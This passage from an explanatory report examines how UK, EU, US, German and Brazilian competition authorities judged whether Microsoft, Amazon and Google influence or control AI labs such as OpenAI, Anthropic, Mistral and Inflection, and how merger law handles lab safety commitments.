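The buyers have had trouble keeping the people they paid for. Luan left Amazon in February 2026, and by June three of Adept's other four co-founders had also left. Shazeer moved to OpenAI less than two years after the deal that brought him back to Google. Researchers can leave a large firm as easily as they left a start-up, and by then they may have become rich enough not to need the firm's money.

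## How competition authorities decided whether a partner controls a lab

When large technology firms invested in AI labs or hired their staff, competition officials had to decide whether the deals counted as mergers. Officials can demand contracts and internal documents that the public never sees, so their decisions are some of the best independent evidence on how much influence partners have. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued five decisions between May 2024 and March 2025. It found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

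### Three levels of control in UK law

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control in UK merger law. An investor with a controlling interest has legal control, usually through a majority of the votes. An investor with de facto control can determine the company's policy in practice without that majority. An investor with material influence can affect the policy, for example by vetoing a proposal, but cannot decide it. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and commercial goals.

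Material influence can come from votes, board seats, supply contracts or loans. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan if the company did not follow a particular policy. The CMA may also consider whether a company is less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects conflict with the investor, so an investor's leverage can count as material influence even if nobody makes a threat.

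In 2024 the CMA could review a deal that gave an investor influence over a lab only if the lab also had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal closes or its main facts become known. If an investor later moves up a level, for example from material influence to de facto control, that counts as a new merger. The CMA considers whether a deal would substantially lessen competition only after the deal passes these tests.

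| Partner and lab | Decision | What decided the case | Material influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Microsoft lacked influence | Ruled out |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | It was a merger, but little threat to competition | Not the issue, because Microsoft took over the team |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply were too low | Never reached |
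| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Google lacked influence | Ruled out |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control | Found, dating from 2019 |

### Mistral and the dependency test

In early 2024, Microsoft bought €15 million of convertible bonds from Mistral, a French AI lab then worth about $2 billion. Converting them would have given Microsoft less than 1% of the company, with no board seat or special veto. But Mistral had also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and sell its main models there, so the CMA had to decide whether such contracts could give a partner influence even without voting power.

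The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that a contract could give a partner control over a lab if it made the lab dependent on the partner. The CMA would consider whether the contract was exclusive and whether it restricted the lab's commercial freedom, such as how the lab sold its technology. It found no such dependence in Mistral's case, because Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing and Mistral could sell its models through Amazon and others.

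MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called this test so "vague and broad" that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology firm's investment in an AI developer. The criticism is partly fair, since a start-up seeking investment cannot easily predict how much dependence is too much. But a test based only on votes would have missed Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

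### Two different answers on Anthropic

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by March 2024 through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. It also had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Civil-society groups argued that large technology firms had structured partnerships like this one to avoid scrutiny (ARTICLE 19, 2024). The trade group CCIA (2024) replied that Amazon was taking a minority stake with no exclusivity, and that Anthropic would remain a separate company.

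The CMA did not settle this disagreement. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and that the two companies did not meet the 25% share of supply threshold. The CMA noted that computing contracts, sales agreements and consultation rights could all contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether they had done so here, so the decision is poor evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

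The Google decision is much better evidence, because the CMA examined the relationship itself. Google had non-voting shares and convertible notes, but no board seat. It also had consultation rights similar to Amazon's, but the CMA found in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that other investors had the same or similar rights, and that their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic had also arranged its computing, sales and funding so that it did not depend on one supplier.

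The companies' internal documents supported this conclusion. They showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but it was mostly technical and about the computing and sales agreements. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy. This is stronger evidence than the contracts alone, because a partner with few formal rights can still influence a lab's decisions.

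The point about other investors is less convincing when they all want the same thing. Amazon might resist if Google asked Anthropic to favour Google's cloud. But both companies earn more from selling computing when Anthropic grows, so neither has an obvious reason to resist pressure for faster growth.

The case also shows how little outsiders may know about these deals. Google first signed a side letter containing some of its rights in October 2022, but the CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

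### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI dated from 2019

The CMA thought Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI materially since its first investment, in July 2019. It based this on the size of Microsoft's investment, its key role in supplying computing and the companies' close commercial and practical ties. Microsoft agreed. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either material influence or de facto control. In September 2024, OpenAI described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. The CMA blacked out the inputs in the published decision.

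Microsoft risked little by accepting that its influence over OpenAI began in 2019, because it was too late for the CMA to review that step. An early date also helped it argue that nothing had changed since. By 2024, OpenAI had a reason to emphasise its dependence on Microsoft, because it wanted looser terms. The CMA also read both companies' internal documents, so it did not have to rely on their word.

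The CMA did not investigate in 2019 because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about a new agreement to invest another $10 billion. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreement had not changed that. Microsoft's influence escaped review because it began before OpenAI was commercially important.

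### Why the CMA did not find control

After Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, the CMA investigated whether Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had become control. It considered Microsoft's funding, governance rights, supply of computing power, and rights over OpenAI's technology.

Microsoft had few formal governance rights over OpenAI. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement did not include that right. The CMA nevertheless saw instances of Microsoft using its position as OpenAI's largest funder "to exert considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. In October 2024, OpenAI said that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the planned restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA classed this right as an ordinary investor protection, but thought the way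 Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

Microsoft could use computing to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The CMA removed most of the details from the published version, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft withheld computing, delayed it or simply enforced the contract.

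The clearest examples concern OpenAI's other partners. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its product using OpenAI's API instead. The published decision does not show that Microsoft vetoed the collaboration, but OpenAI evidently thought it had to discuss it with Microsoft. In the same six months, Apple proposed putting ChatGPT features on its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal.

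The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft. Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors, and dealt mainly with Altman and his colleagues. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the letter threatening to leave. It also found that Microsoft's advice on the new directors, given through Altman, was not decisive. Larry Summers's appointment despite Microsoft's objection is consistent with this finding, but two other candidates Microsoft opposed did not join the board, which fits it less well.

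OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which targeted Microsoft's existing business customers, and in May 2024 it announced features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. It had raised $6.6 billion from several investors and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, and Altman was the only executive on it. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could heavily influence OpenAI's commercial policy but not determine it.

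The date of the decision probably mattered a lot. The CMA assessed whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI as of March 2025, and it relied particularly on recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing. Microsoft had given up full exclusivity only six weeks earlier. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that important parts of the partnership had changed during the inquiry. The investigation itself may therefore have weakened Microsoft's influence, although OpenAI's enormous demand for computing was already a good reason for Microsoft to let it use other suppliers. The decision does not settle whether Microsoft had de facto control when OpenAI depended on it most.

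Microsoft has since gained ordinary shares through OpenAI's restructuring and can vote them on removing directors, but it lost its remaining exclusivity in April 2026. An inquiry today would have to give more weight to Microsoft's votes and less to its computing contracts.

### Inflection and positions in Germany and Brussels

The central question in the Inflection case was whether Microsoft had taken over a business when it hired nearly all of the lab's staff and licensed its technology, and the CMA decided that it had. By hiring the core team, Microsoft had acquired Inflection's "collective know-how", which might be enough by itself to count as a business, according to a passage that Bird & Bird quoted. *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, by the law firm Linklaters, explains that the CMA also gave weight to Microsoft's access to Inflection's intellectual property.

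The CMA cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial reduction in competition. Inflection had only a small presence in the UK. The decision still makes it harder for firms to avoid UK merger review by hiring a company's team without buying the company.

Germany's Federal Cartel Office took a similar view of the law. On 29 November 2024, it announced that hiring another business's team may be subject to German merger control in certain circumstances, according to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024).

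Fortune (2024) reported that the European Commission saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft and OpenAI because their partnership fell short of the EU's definition of a takeover. EU merger law generally requires "decisive influence", a higher standard than material influence. The Commission's position is therefore consistent with the UK finding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but not control.

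### The FTC study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a different legal power, Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it order companies to provide information for a general study without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it demanded information from both sides of three partnerships: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. According to the FTC, these partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment by the time of its staff report in January 2025.

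FTC staff found that the cloud companies had "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", though these varied between partnerships, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). They also found that labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud, an arrangement the staff called circular spending.

Labs also gave their partners sensitive technical and business information that other companies might not be able to get. This information can help a cloud company compete with the lab even if the company has no vote or board seat there. According to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025), FTC staff also thought the partnerships might affect access to computing and engineers. The FTC reported that Lina Khan, then its chair, warned that partnerships could "create lock-in, deprive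 start-ups of key AI inputs, and reveal sensitive information".

The staff described what the contracts allowed and the risks to competition, but did not decide whether any partner controlled a lab, so their findings are compatible with the CMA's decision on Google. A right to be consulted can worry officials studying a whole market even if it is too weak to show material influence in one case.

Two Republican commissioners supported the report's release in part and dissented in part. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that AI could drive innovation, economic growth and productivity. Melissa Holyoak joined his statement and wrote her own. Neither opposed tougher treatment of large technology firms. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs saw in their statements the same support for stronger enforcement that both had expressed before,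 and it expected the new administration to examine the AI industry more closely.

### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

In November 2024, the US Justice Department asked the judge in its case over Google's search monopoly to make the company sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

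A forced sale would have ended Google's influence as a shareholder, but it might not have made Anthropic more independent. Google would still have supplied Anthropic with computing. A quick sale could also have lowered the value of Anthropic's shares when it needed to raise money. And if the shares had the same terms as Anthropic's current Class N stock, unaffiliated buyers would have received voting rights that Google never had.

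### Decisions and inquiries in 2026

Brazil's competition authority, Cade, closed its investigation of Amazon and Anthropic on 23 September 2026. It found that the companies did not have to notify it of their deals, partly because Anthropic's turnover in Brazil was too low, according to Gazeta's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa*. But unlike the CMA, Cade also examined the relationship between the two companies.

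José Levi, who led the case, found that Amazon and Anthropic were increasingly interdependent but had no joint decision-making body, shared budget, mixed team or joint pricing. He also found that the power to make decisions had not fundamentally changed. He concluded that the companies had gradually moved closer to a joint enterprise but had not formed one. Cade can look again if the relationship changes. His findings are the most recent official evidence on Amazon's influence, but a partner can have a lot of leverage without sharing a budget or a team.

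No authority appears to have opened an inquiry because of Anthropic's listing. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that its ties to cloud companies had already attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

The UK turnover test would probably not stop a new inquiry. The £70 million threshold was about $88 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024. Bercea gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.29 billion, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if slightly more than 0.5% of that revenue came from the UK. If the threshold were twice as high, the share needed would still be only about 1.1%.

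The CMA would still need a recent deal to review. Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares alongside the listing might qualify, if it helped give Google material influence over Anthropic. The case that Anthropic depends on Google is stronger than it was in 2024, because Anthropic now has a contract with Google worth more than $110 billion that it cannot easily leave, and some of Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic also has several suppliers and far more cash, and Google still has no ordinary votes.

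Most other competition work in 2026 has not addressed whether a partner controls a lab. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update*, US agencies signalled that they were watching deals that combine hiring with licences. But in February a federal court in Texas struck down rules that had required merging companies to disclose much more. The European Commission published draft merger guidelines, its first major revision in two decades. In the UK, the CMA concluded its inquiry into the cloud market and opened another into Microsoft's software licensing.

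Investigations continued at the end of the year. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, described US and European inquiries into the risk that a few firms could monopolise key parts of the AI industry. On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU proceedings over incidents that summer, a separate matter from who influences the labs.

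### Safety and public purpose

Merger officials ask whether a partner can affect a lab's commercial policy, and then whether the deal harms competition. They do not normally ask whether the partner weakens the lab's safety commitments or public purpose. If a partner persuaded a lab to cut its safety tests from three months to one, officials might treat this as evidence of influence, but the change would not necessarily reduce competition. Customers would get another model two months earlier, which could even make the market look more competitive.

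Safety came up in the UK inquiries only as evidence about influence. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. In the Google case, the CMA asked whether any trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked at Google. To Anthropic's knowledge, none had. The question was a sensible check for hidden influence, but the CMA had no reason to assess whether the trustees could protect Anthropic's mission.

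Competition law can also make it harder for labs to slow down together. An agreement among leading labs to delay their most powerful models might reduce a danger to the public, but competitors agreeing to hold back products is a classic antitrust concern. In September 2026 a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

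The attorneys general of Delaware and California could ask about OpenAI's mission because a nonprofit controlled the company. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so no competition authority or charity regulator has that role at Anthropic. If a partner persuaded Anthropic to neglect its public benefit purpose without harming competition, the trustees could replace directors, and shareholders with enough stock could sue, but merger officials would probably have no legal grounds to intervene.
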